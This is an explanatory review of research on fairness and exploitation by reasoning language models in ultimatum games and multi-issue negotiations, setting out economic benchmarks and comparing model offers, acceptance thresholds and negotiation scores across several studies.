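# Fairness and exploitation by reasoning models in ultimatum games and multi-issue negotiations

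## How can fairness and exploitation in bargaining be measured?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate thinking before it answers, while other language models answer at once. Early examples are OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, both from early 2025. Developers and users can often set a limit on how much thinking a model may do, called its reasoning budget, which is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

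According to *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), a study of negotiation games between leading models, many institutions and individuals already let language models act in negotiations. The person or firm a model bargains for is its principal, and the other party, whether a model, a program or a person, is its counterpart. A model that thinks for longer might get its principal a better price, possibly at the expense of a counterpart that thinks less, or it might overreach and lose the deal. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a standard for what counts as a fair deal, and they have mostly borrowed their standards from economics.

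### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, which has only one round, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other player, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing.

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back. The responder decides last, choosing between the offer and nothing. A responder who cares only about money therefore takes any positive amount, even one cent out of ten dollars. A proposer who can work this out offers one cent and keeps $9.99.

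The game has other equilibria, as Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. Suppose the responder will refuse anything under half, and the proposer, expecting this, offers half. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and the same reasoning applies to any other split. Backward induction rules these equilibria out because the responder's threat to refuse low offers is not credible. Once the proposer has made a low offer, the responder loses money by refusing it.

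In experiments, responders do reject low offers. Werner Güth and two students published the first experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. *Ultimatum game* (Tisserand, 2014) drew on 42 articles and found a mean offer of 42.3%. The most common offer is exactly half. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026), which summarizes several meta-analyses, reports that fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth or less, whereas backward induction predicts that roughly all of them would be that low.

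It is tempting to read a 40% offer as kindness, but much of it is prudence. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls towards zero for offers below 20%, and that once refusals are counted, proposers earn most by offering either about 40% or half. The dictator game, in which the recipient has no power to refuse, gives a rough way to separate the two motives. In *Individual differences in decision making*, the same participants offered on average 47% of five dollars in the ultimatum game and 24% in the dictator game, where the commonest gift was nothing at all. On those figures about half of the ultimatum offer was there to avoid a refusal. (The dictator game always came second, which may have affected the result.)

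The human benchmark also varies. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite an average offer of 26% among 21 participants in the Peruvian Amazon and 51% among 11 in Japan. Almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, according to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that the share offered falls by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest sums in their data. The source of the money matters more. When experimenters auctioned off the two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, equal splits almost disappeared and responders got around a third. The finding that people offer 40% therefore describes how strangers, many of them students, divide windfall money in a laboratory. A model that offers 30% in a story about a business deal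 may be doing what people would do in that situation.

To measure what responders will accept, researchers can show them real offers and record which ones they reject. Or they can ask each responder beforehand for a minimum acceptable offer, the lowest share the responder would take, and automatically reject anything lower. The second method gives an exact threshold for every responder, and the mean across human studies is 27.1%. But Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept offers when they had to commit in advance, so a model's stated threshold is best compared with people's stated thresholds, not with how often people reject actual offers.

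### Dislike of inequality and the responder's threshold

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed an explanation for refusals that researchers still use to turn them into a number. They assumed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones with less. For a player who receives x while the counterpart receives y, the player's utility is

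U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

Here a measures the dislike of being behind and b the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b lies between zero and one and is no larger than a.

The responder's threshold follows in a few lines. Let the sum be 1 and the offer s, with s below one half. A responder who accepts gets s, the proposer gets 1 − s, and the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − a(1 − 2s). Rejecting is worth zero, since both players then have nothing and there is no inequality to dislike. The responder accepts when

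s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ a / (1 + 2a).

With a = 0, the threshold is zero and the responder behaves as backward induction predicts. The threshold rises to 25% with a = 0.5, about 33% with a = 1, and 44% with a = 4. It never reaches 50%, however large a becomes, so no responder in this model rejects an equal split.

A proposer's offer depends on the other coefficient, b. Offering one more cent costs the proposer a cent but narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2b cents to them. A proposer with b above 0.5 therefore offers half even without fear of refusal. Other proposers offer as little as they think the responder will accept.

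To fit the human experiments, Fehr and Schmidt supposed that 30% of people have a = 0, 30% have a = 0.5, 30% have a = 1 and 10% have a = 4. Under these assumptions, a proposer who cares only about money and does not know the responder's type does best by offering a third of the sum. That offer succeeds with 90% of responders, so the proposer expects to keep 60% of the sum. An offer just above zero succeeds with only 30%, for an expected share of about 30%. An offer of a quarter leaves the proposer three quarters but succeeds with 60%, for an expected 45%. An offer of 44% always succeeds but leaves the proposer 56%.

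More reasoning does not push offers in one fixed direction, even for a purely selfish proposer. Careful thought leads to an offer near zero if the proposer assumes that its counterpart cares only about money, but to a third or more if it assumes an ordinary person. Some human participants do reason their way to the low offer, and Güth and Kocher note that they then fail to get a deal more often than not.

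The value of *a* is uncertain. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, collected 85 estimates from 26 articles and found a mean *a* of 0.426, which corresponds to a threshold of about 23% under the formula. The estimates varied widely with the task and the participants, and about a quarter of those for *a* were zero or negative. For a language model, which receives no money from the game, *a* at most summarizes which offers it rejects.

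A high threshold for accepting offers doesn't prove that a player is fair, either. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, point out that disliking being behind means putting a negative weight on the other person's gain, which is spite. In their model, some spite is both necessary and sufficient for refusing a positive offer, and moral concern only amplifies it. When they fitted the model to experimental data, they found two types who would refuse low offers: people who share a good deal in the dictator game, and people who share nothing. Telling these types apart requires the same player's offers as well as their refusals, which is a reason to test a model as both proposer and responder.

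### Reservation values and surplus

Most bargains are over something for sale, not a pot of free money. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and the buyer has a budget of 100. These are their reservation values, the worst prices each would accept before walking away. The difference, 60, is the surplus, the total gain from a sale. If they settle on a price of 82, the seller gains 42 and the buyer gains 18. The seller's surplus share is 42/60, or 70%.

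Researchers can calculate the share exactly in an experiment because they assign the reservation values. Outside the laboratory, each side usually keeps its value private.

A surplus share can mislead when it covers only completed deals. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. A seller who holds out for 82 and closes half of the sales gets 70% of the surplus in each completed deal but earns an average of 21 per attempt. A seller who settles for 70 every time gets only 50% of the surplus but earns 30 per attempt. The first seller looks like the tougher bargainer but serves the principal worse, so any comparison of surplus shares should also report the agreement rate.

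### Creating value, claiming value and exploitation

When two parties negotiate only a price, one side's gain is the other's loss. A multi-issue negotiation covers several terms that the parties value differently, so trading one term for another can help both. Suppose A and B must divide two issues. Issue X is worth 70 points to A and 30 to B, and issue Y is worth 30 to A and 70 to B. Without a deal, both get nothing.

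| Agreement | A's points | B's points | Total | A's points × B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 |
| A takes X, B takes Y | 70 | 70 | 140 | 4,900 |
| A takes X and 40% of Y | 82 | 42 | 124 | 3,444 |

Splitting every issue equally looks fair but yields 40 fewer points in total than a trade that gives each side all of the issue it cares about more. This trade is also the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal. Changing the trade lowers the product, because each percent of Y that A takes adds 0.3 points to A and removes 0.7 from B, and each percent of X that B takes adds 0.3 points to B and removes 0.7 from A.

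The mathematician John Nash proposed this rule in 1950. It is appealing because it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) lists as efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Efficiency means that no other agreement would be better for one side without being worse for the other. Symmetry means that parties in identical positions get identical gains. Scale invariance means that multiplying one side's points by ten does not change which agreement the rule picks, which is useful when an experimenter has made up the points. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing an agreement the rule did not pick does not change which one it picks.

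Moving from the halved deal to the traded one creates value because the total rises from 100 to 140 and both sides are better off. Claiming value means getting a larger share of the total. In the last row of the table, A gets 12 points more than under the Nash solution and B gets 28 fewer, so A's claiming also destroyed value. Claiming doesn't always do this. If A could have demanded a payment worth 12 points to both sides, the result would have been 82 and 58, and the total would have stayed at 140.

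B ends up with 42, which is worse than naive halving but far better than no deal, so a counterpart that cannot see the better agreements may well accept. In the sense relevant to the studies of language models, exploitation means taking more than a stated fair benchmark at the expense of a less able or less informed counterpart. If A and B are equally capable and B simply bargained poorly this time, 82 to 42 is hard bargaining rather than exploitation. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton thesis, measures exploitation with an index that compares outcomes with a fair baseline. In its games about dividing items and negotiating a diplomatic accord, the baseline is the Nash bargaining solution. In its third game, where the players jointly fund projects, the baseline is Lindahl cost sharing, under which each player pays in proportion to the benefit it receives.

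The result of such an index depends heavily on the benchmark, which in turn depends on what happens if talks fail. In the sale above, with reservation values of 40 and 100, the Nash solution is a price of 70, so a seller who gets 82 has taken 12 too much. If a second buyer will pay 60, the seller's reservation value rises to 60, the surplus shrinks to 40, and the Nash price becomes 80, which makes 82 almost exactly fair. In the ultimatum game, the Nash solution is an equal split because both sides get nothing without a deal, while backward induction gives the responder almost nothing. An offer of 10% is thus 40 percentage points short of fair by the first standard and more generous than a purely selfish player need be by the second. Whether a writer calls it "rational" or "exploitative" depends mostly on which standard they have chosen.

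### Three ways to compare models

Researchers can learn about reasoning from these measures only by comparing a model that reasons with one that does not. Studies make this comparison in three ways, which support quite different conclusions.

The cleanest way to test how reasoning affects bargaining is to run the same model with reasoning on and off, or with a larger and a smaller reasoning budget. The model's knowledge and training stay fixed, so any difference in its offers comes from the reasoning. Only one side's reasoning should change, because if both sides reason more and become tougher, they may still split the surplus evenly, and the effect will show up only as more failed deals.

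An easier way to test the effect of reasoning is to keep the model the same and change its instructions. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,700 ultimatum games over ten dollars, played by six models. Each model answered directly in some games. In others it had to think step by step, or to consider its own beliefs, desires and intentions, those of its counterpart, or both. However, a prompt that asks for the counterpart's desires changes what the model thinks about as well as how much it thinks, and following a prompt is different from having learned to reason in training. The comparison with human play is also limited, because each player was told to be greedy, fair or selfless, and a game could run for five rounds, so an early refusal did not forfeit the money.

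Reasoning training may give a model bargaining habits that persist when reasoning is switched off. If the model bargains similarly with reasoning on and off, the reasoning itself may make no difference, or the training may already have changed how it bargains in both modes.

Sibling models, which share a common base but differ in whether they received reasoning training, help with that problem. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by further training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on reasoning text from the much larger R1. Comparing it with the plain Qwen model would show the effect of that training but not which part of the training was responsible, because such training can also alter a model's tone, its caution and how it interprets the user's request. If the reasoning sibling's thinking can be turned off, researchers can measure the effect of thinking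 by comparing its behavior with thinking on and off, and the effect of training by comparing its behavior with thinking off to that of the plain sibling.

Studies often test a reasoning model without its non-reasoning sibling. Yadav and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model without the plain Qwen, as did Araujo and Uhlig (2026) in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, which compared six models from five makers. The models whose size is public ranged from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the DeepSeek model could use up to 2,000 tokens while the others were limited to 200. If the DeepSeek model offers a different share from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the cause could be the reasoning, the maker, the size or the token limit.

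The remaining design sets stronger models against weaker ones. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* ranks its models by their LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes on which of two anonymous answers is better, and *The Illusion of Rationality* pits leading models against each other in pairs. This design is the most relevant test for a principal who worries about facing a better-equipped counterpart. It is weak evidence about reasoning, however, because reasoning is at most one of the differences between the models. The stronger model may well also be newer, larger and trained differently.

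Differences between companies make it especially hard to attribute a bargaining result to a model's capability. In a bargaining game with private information, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that capability mainly affected how much value a deal created, while the division of that value varied markedly between providers. If a strong model from one company beats a weak model from another, its larger share may come from the company's style of training. Comparing models from a single company removes that explanation, but differences in size and age could still explain the result. Researchers also cannot avoid mixed pairings by having each model bargain with a copy of itself, because behaviour in those games did not carry over directly to games against other companies' models.

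## Do reasoning models offer less and accept less in the ultimatum game?

The most direct evidence comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which compared models that answer at once with reasoning models from the same developer: OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with its Thinking version, DeepSeek's V3 with R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on. The models came out between May 2024 and early 2025. Each model played each game 100 times, for points, against a partner who existed only in the prompt.

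The Claude pair is a single model with reasoning switched off or on, with a budget of 6,144 tokens when it is on. Each of the other pairs consists of two separate models. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share their training data and methods because their release dates are close. But o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and OpenAI may have changed more than the reasoning in that time.

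These models played the ultimatum game only as responders. The closest thing to an offer is the amount the model gave in the dictator game, where it started with 100 points and its partner with none. The table gives the average answers in both games, out of 100 points.

| Pair | Gift, no reasoning | Gift, reasoning | Minimum acceptable offer, no reasoning | Minimum acceptable offer, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
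| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Thinking | 47.3 | 29.7 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 48.8 | 27.6 | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0 | 32.1 | lower | higher |

### Gifts

The reasoning models gave less in all four pairs (P < 0.001 in each), but their patterns of giving differed. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 of 100 games. o1 gave nothing in 16 games and probably gave exactly half in the other 84, since that would produce the published average of 42.0 and standard deviation of 18.3. R1 gave about 28 points nearly every time, with a standard deviation of only 4.2.

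Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that a dictator gives half if *b* is above 0.5 and nothing if *b* is below 0.5. o1's answers look like a mixture of these two types of player, while R1's steady 28 resembles neither.

The reasoning models were less generous than the non-reasoning models, which have a much stronger habit of splitting equally than people do. Reasoning reduced that habit, but all four reasoning models still gave more as dictators than people did in one experiment, where participants played both games and gave an average of 24% as dictators.

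These gifts are not ultimatum offers. People offer far more when the recipient can refuse, and a model that gives away 28 points when it doesn't have to might offer 40 or 50 when a refusal would leave it with nothing.

### The lowest acceptable offer

For the ultimatum game, Li and Shirado asked each model to name its minimum acceptable offer, from 0 to 100 points. Their results table labels this figure an acceptance rate, although a lower figure means that a model would accept a wider range of offers. The 0.068 listed for o1 means that, on average, o1 would accept any offer of at least 6.8 points, not that it accepted 7% of offers.

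The responder results are mixed. o1 asked for less than GPT-4o, but the evidence is weak (P = 0.083), since a gap this large would appear about one time in twelve even if the two models did not differ. The Gemini gap is smaller still. However, R1 asked for more than twice as much as V3, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, and Claude also asked for more with thinking on.

A player who cares only about points gives nothing as dictator and accepts any offer as responder. Compared with their non-reasoning counterparts, o1 and Gemini's Thinking model were closer to this behavior in both games, giving less as dictators and accepting smaller offers as responders. R1 and Claude with reasoning also gave less as dictators, but they demanded more as responders. Only the Claude comparison used the same model with and without reasoning, so the study's cleanest comparison contradicts the idea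 that reasoning makes a model accept smaller offers.

Demanding more is not obviously good bargaining in this setting. The partner makes the offer without knowing the threshold, so a high threshold cannot raise the offer and can only lead the model to reject a small gain and get nothing. A model might still set a high threshold if it interprets the question as asking what would be fair, or if it takes into account possible future dealings with the same partner, which the prompt describes as "uncertain".

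A desire to punish unfairness does not explain the increase well either, because R1 refused more low offers than V3 but took revenge less often in another of the study's games. In that game, the model had shared with a partner who gave nothing back, and could then give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. The reasoning model did so less often than its counterpart in all four pairs, including Claude's. The rates were 79% against 90% for DeepSeek, 74% against 100% for Gemini, and 4% against 13% for OpenAI.

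Most of these thresholds are low by human standards. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a threshold of 10% corresponds to an *a* of 0.125, and one of 6.8% to about 0.08. R1's 21.9% corresponds to 0.39, close to the human average of 0.43. GPT-4o, V3 and both Gemini models would accept about a third of the 27.1% that people ask for on average, so reasoning did not introduce the willingness to accept poor offers.

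Whether accepting low offers is a failing is debatable. A person who refuses two dollars out of ten punishes the proposer and upholds a norm. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that a machine's refusal lacks this social meaning. On that view, a model acting on someone's behalf has little reason to refuse the two dollars.

People rarely offer a tenth of the pot or less, so responders with thresholds of 7% and 10% would do almost equally well against people. The difference begins to matter against a proposer that makes tiny offers, as at least one widely used model does.

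### Offers from six unrelated models

Araujo and Uhlig tested their six mismatched models as proposers as well as responders. The pot was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model played for itself in half of the prompts and advised a user in the other half. The counterpart was either a person or another AI model. They ran each combination at least 50 times, starting each run with a blank context.

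| Model | Mean offer (%) | Mean minimum acceptable offer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

The DeepSeek model, the only one the study treats as a reasoning model, is in the middle of both columns. GPT-5 mini comes closest to what backward induction predicts, offering little and accepting almost anything. OpenAI built it to reason before answering, with an adjustable amount of effort, but Araujo and Uhlig classed it with the ordinary instruction-following models and capped its answers at 200 tokens. It is unclear how much it reasoned in these games.

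The other models also reasoned a little before answering, because the required format put a written rationale before the numbers. Even Mistral and the Llamas wrote a sentence or two. All this makes the study poor evidence about reasoning itself, though it is much better evidence of how widely models vary and of what changes a given model's offer.

One such influence is the size of the pot. For each tenfold increase, the average offer fell by 5 percentage points for the DeepSeek model and for Mistral, 9 for the large Llama and 13 for the small one. Gemma's rose by 6, and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. For the DeepSeek model, this means a drop from about 41% of a $10 pot to 25% of a $10,000 pot. Several of these models react to stakes more strongly than people, whose offers change little with the sum. As a responder, the DeepSeek model also accepted less as the pot grew, with the smallest share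 it would accept falling from about 24% to 4% over the same range.

### "Human" and "AI" as labels

The prompt described the counterpart as either a "person" or "another artificial intelligence model", though no people took part in these games. This wording often mattered more than the amount of money at stake. The next table gives approximate average offers across the four pot sizes for three of the models, calculated from Araujo and Uhlig's regression coefficients.

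| Who the model plays for, and against whom | DeepSeek distill (%) | GPT-5 mini (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, against an AI | 30 | 7 | 28 |
| Itself, against a person | 50 | 18 | 20 |
| A user, against an AI | 10 | 1 | 43 |
| A user, against a person | 48 | 4 | 3 |

The DeepSeek model offered 33% on average, but few of its offers were close to that. It offered people about half, regardless of the size of the pot or whom it was playing for. When it advised a user facing an AI, it recommended offering a tenth. When it played for itself against another AI, it offered 54% of a $10 pot but 6% of a $10,000 pot.

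A careful proposer would offer roughly half to people and less to machines if it expected people to refuse unfair offers and machines to accept anything. This pattern fits the idea that reasoning affects offers through beliefs about the counterpart. But a proposer with those beliefs would not offer a machine 54% of $10, and the study did not include the same model without reasoning training, so the pattern may not be caused by reasoning at all.

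GPT-5 mini also offered people more than machines, but when advising a user it recommended offering people only 4%, compared with the 18% it offered when playing for itself. A user who followed that advice in a real ultimatum game would nearly always end up with nothing. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which offered another AI about 92% of the pot in a $10 game when playing for itself, but recommended that a user offer only about 20%. Models evidently answer "how much do you propose?" and "how much should I propose?" differently, so testing a model when it plays for itself may be a poor way to predict how it will act for someone else.

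The models' offers are also inconsistent with their acceptance thresholds. The DeepSeek model recommended that users offer an AI 10%. When it played the AI receiving an offer from a person, its minimum acceptable offer was about 27% of $10 and 13% of $10,000, and it would have rejected the recommended 10% at every stake.

### The reasons the models gave

Araujo and Uhlig sorted the rationales into three styles. In one, the model applies backward induction and proposes the minimum. For example, GPT-5 mini wrote in one game that "offering 1% maximizes our return". Models that reason this way often warn that real people may refuse out of a sense of fairness, but the offer they recommend doesn't always reflect the warning.

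Others appeal to equity. The DeepSeek model justified an equal split of $10 as a way to give both sides a reason to accept.

The most surprising rationales are those for offering more than half. In them, rejection is the main danger, and giving up more and more of the pot is the way to avoid it. Mistral advised one user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. But almost nobody rejects an equal split, so offering more than half barely lowers the risk of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that these offers result from training on human ratings, which rewards politeness and helpfulness. Their experiment cannot confirm this because it did not include versions of the models without that training.

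Some of the models misapplied game theory terms. They described the ultimatum game as zero-sum, though a refusal leaves both players worse off, or recommended tit-for-tat in a game with one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated rationale does not establish how it arrived at its number. For instance, models often still used the language of fairness in their rationales when they moved away from equal splits.

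### Is a low offer shrewd?

Araujo and Uhlig judged the offers as business decisions by calculating how much of the best available payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of 25% or more and refuses anything lower, so a proposer facing a person does best by offering 25% and keeping 75%. A proposer who offers half keeps 50% and gives up a third of that best payoff, while one whose offer is refused gives up all of it.

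By this measure, a user who followed the DeepSeek model's advice against a person would have given up 31% of the attainable payoff. The figure is 58% for Mistral, 83% for the large Llama, 92% for GPT-5 mini and 100% for Gemma, whose recommendations all fell below the 25% line. When the models played for themselves against a person, GPT-5 mini gave up less, about 60%, because it offered more. The small Llama's offers would have succeeded, but it gave up 77% because it offered over four fifths of the pot.

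When the responder was an AI, Araujo and Uhlig used each model's own average threshold instead of 25%. GPT-5 mini forwent only 8% when playing for itself, the best result of the six, as its low offers work well against a counterpart like itself. But it forwent 96% when advising a user against an AI. Nearly all of its recommended offers fell just short of the average threshold of about 0.8%, although the offers averaged about 1%. With a slightly lower threshold, nearly all of them would have succeeded.

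The 25% line for people has a similar weakness. People's thresholds vary, and the average stated one is a little above 25%, but the line assumes that everyone has the same threshold and that the proposer knows it. This makes 25% look ideal and 50% look wasteful. As an illustration, the table gives the share of the pot that a proposer can expect to keep against three kinds of responder: one who accepts anything, one who refuses everything below 25%, and one drawn at random from the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. In that population, the four offers succeed with 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of people.

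| Offer | Accepts anything | Refuses below 25% | Fehr and Schmidt's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 92.5% | 0% | 27.8% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini's average offer of 7.5% is the best of the four against a responder who accepts anything and the worst against the other two. In the mixed population, the offer has a 30% chance of acceptance and leaves the proposer 92.5% of the pot, so its expected return is 27.8% of the pot, about half that of a 40% offer. Real people accept offers that small less than 30% of the time, so the actual return would be even lower. An offer of 7.5% would need a 54% chance of acceptance to match an equal split.

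The equal split also looks less wasteful here than in Araujo and Uhlig's calculation. The best offer to this population is a third, which leaves the proposer with 60% on average. A proposer who offers half therefore gives up a sixth of the attainable payoff, compared with a third in their calculation. A principal who dislikes risk may reasonably accept that loss in exchange for a nearly certain deal.

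Suppose now that the proposer doesn't know whether the counterpart is a person from this population or a model that accepts anything. Let *q* be the probability that it is such a model. A proposer who offers 7.5% keeps an average of (27.75 + 64.75*q*)% of the pot, and one who offers 40% keeps (54 + 6*q*)%. The low offer is better only if *q* is above about 0.45, so always making low offers makes sense only if the counterpart is quite likely to be a model that accepts anything. Going by its stated threshold of 21.9%, R1 would reject the 7.5% offer.

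### Other and newer tests

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of games played by language models, cites an ultimatum experiment by Ayato Kitadai and colleagues as finding that better reasoning brings models closer to the game-theoretic solution. The experiment appeared in June 2024, before the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, so "reasoning ability" there means general capability, and the comparison is between stronger and weaker models. The review concludes that models are "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging than humans" in bargaining and related games. In the ultimatum game, that could mean either higher or lower offers, since a fairer proposer offers more and one closer to the backward-induction equilibrium offers less.

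Yadav and colleagues included two reasoning models, o3-mini and the DeepSeek distill, in multi-round ultimatum games in which each model played against itself. The DeepSeek games took the fewest rounds, but the two reasoning models agreed about as often as the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two Llama models came closest to equal payoffs overall and failed to agree more often. Each player had an assigned attitude, so these results do not establish how the models bargain by default.

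*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) manipulated thinking more cleanly, but in individual choices rather than bargaining. It switched thinking on and off in two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared the Think and Instruct versions of another small model, Olmo 3. The models chose between a certain sum and a gamble. With thinking on, the smaller Qwen3 model switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average. Non-thinking models often chose almost without regard to the amounts. The thinking models maximized their expected gains without being told to.

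If that tendency carried over to the ultimatum game, a thinking responder would accept every positive offer. The study's ultimatum test instead measured how refusals changed when the researchers induced sadness or disgust, through the prompt or by altering the model's internal activations. The models decided whether to accept each whole-dollar offer below half of pots ranging from $5 to $15. Refusals rose in most of the models, as they do in people. Emotional content unrelated to the money can thus shift a responder's threshold, but the test does not isolate the effect of thinking on refusals.

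The same study suggests that a model that chooses consistently may not bargain hard. The researchers asked the smaller Qwen3 model, with thinking on, for the lowest price at which it would sell ordinary objects such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for them. On average, it named $5.17 as a seller and $7.89 as a buyer, whereas people usually ask for more than they would pay. A model with these reservation values would make concessions in both roles, even if its choices between gambles were consistent. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may lead the model to name a "fair" price when the task calls for a self-interested one.

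The most recent models with published ultimatum results are from early 2026. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models offered between 40% and 50% in the ultimatum game, around or above the human average. OpenAI's newest models offered less, and also claimed more in a related game in which both players state their demands simultaneously. These ultimatum results are not directly comparable with one-shot play, because most of the games ran for ten rounds with the full history visible, which gives a responder a reason to refuse early offers to get better ones later. The most capable models also played only against fixed, pre-programmed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

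Affonso's study isolates the effect of reasoning to some degree by comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's V3 with R1. In all three pairs, thinking improved play in games that reward looking several steps ahead. It had little effect on cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain at a partner's expense. Haiku cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 28.5% and 26.5%. R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, 36.6% against 31.0%. In Li and Shirado's one-shot games, R1 never cooperated, while V3 cooperated in 23% of the public-goods games, where players can contribute to a shared pot.

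Across all 25 models, the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than reasoning, size or generation did. Affonso also found that cooperative models did not demand less when dividing a sum, so this result may not apply to ultimatum offers. But the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's offers also suggests that the developer matters, which makes it hard to attribute GPT-5 mini's offer of 7.5% to reasoning. Affonso, too, lists GPT-5 mini as a standard model without thinking, although it may well have reasoned before it answered. Running it at its lowest and highest reasoning effort, with the same prompts and enough tokens for both, would show whether reasoning or the developer explains its low offer.

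## Does more reasoning win a larger share in longer negotiations?

Tests that vary how much a model reasons in negotiations of many turns have mostly found that more reasoning leads to more deals and to deals worth more in total, but has little effect on the share won by the side that reasons. Reasoning has more to improve in these negotiations than in an ultimatum game, where a model only makes or answers one offer. In a longer negotiation, it can also probe its counterpart, trade one term for another and recover from an offer that fails.

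### Better results for the two sides together

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared six pairs of models with reasoning on and off, in three dialogue games played in English, German and Italian. The models date from late 2024 to autumn 2025. Both players in a game were copies of the same model.

In Deal or No Deal, the players divide a set of items that each values differently. They exchange messages for up to five turns and then submit secret claims. If the claims conflict, both score nothing. In half of the games, each player tries to maximize its own score, and in the other half, each tries to maximize the sum of both scores. In Air Balloon Survival, the players must agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon with a weight limit, and each again has private values. In Clean Up, which is closer to a puzzle, each player sees only its own grid of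 objects, and the two must make their grids identical.

The score runs from 0 to 100. It combines the quality of the results with the percentage of games that the models completed within the rules. The table gives averages over all games and languages.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
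| Qwen3 80B, Instruct and Thinking versions | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and its R1 distillation | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

Reasoning raised GPT-5's score in every language, by between 24.6 points (Italian) and 37.0 points (German), but made it almost four times as expensive to run. GPT-5 mini came within two points of GPT-5 and cost less.

The amount of thinking did not predict the result. Hakimov and colleagues had GPT-5 check a sample of reasoning traces for loops, meaning a thought or action that recurs at least three times. Loops were very rare in Claude's traces. They appeared in about a third of the traces from the distilled Llama, which did worse than the plain Llama, and in more than half of Nemotron's. But Qwen3 still did well, even though 60% of its traces contained loops. It also produced nearly four times as many tokens as most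 of the other models.

These scores do not measure who got the larger share. When each player in Deal or No Deal pursues its own score, quality depends only on how efficient the deal is. In one example, the players divide a book, two hats and two balls. A values each ball at 4 points, each hat at 1 and the book at 0. B values the book at 6 and every other item at 1. They agree that A takes both balls and a hat, for 9 points, and B takes the book and a hat, for 7. This deal is efficient, but giving B everything would also be efficient.

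The balloon game penalizes lopsided deals because its score is the harmonic mean of the two players' results, which is low whenever either result is low. GPT-5's score in the English version rose from 80.1 to 98.0 with reasoning on, so its deals cannot have become much more one-sided. Some of the improvement across the games probably came from following the rules better, since a single formatting error ended a game of Deal or No Deal.

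### More deals, at almost the same price

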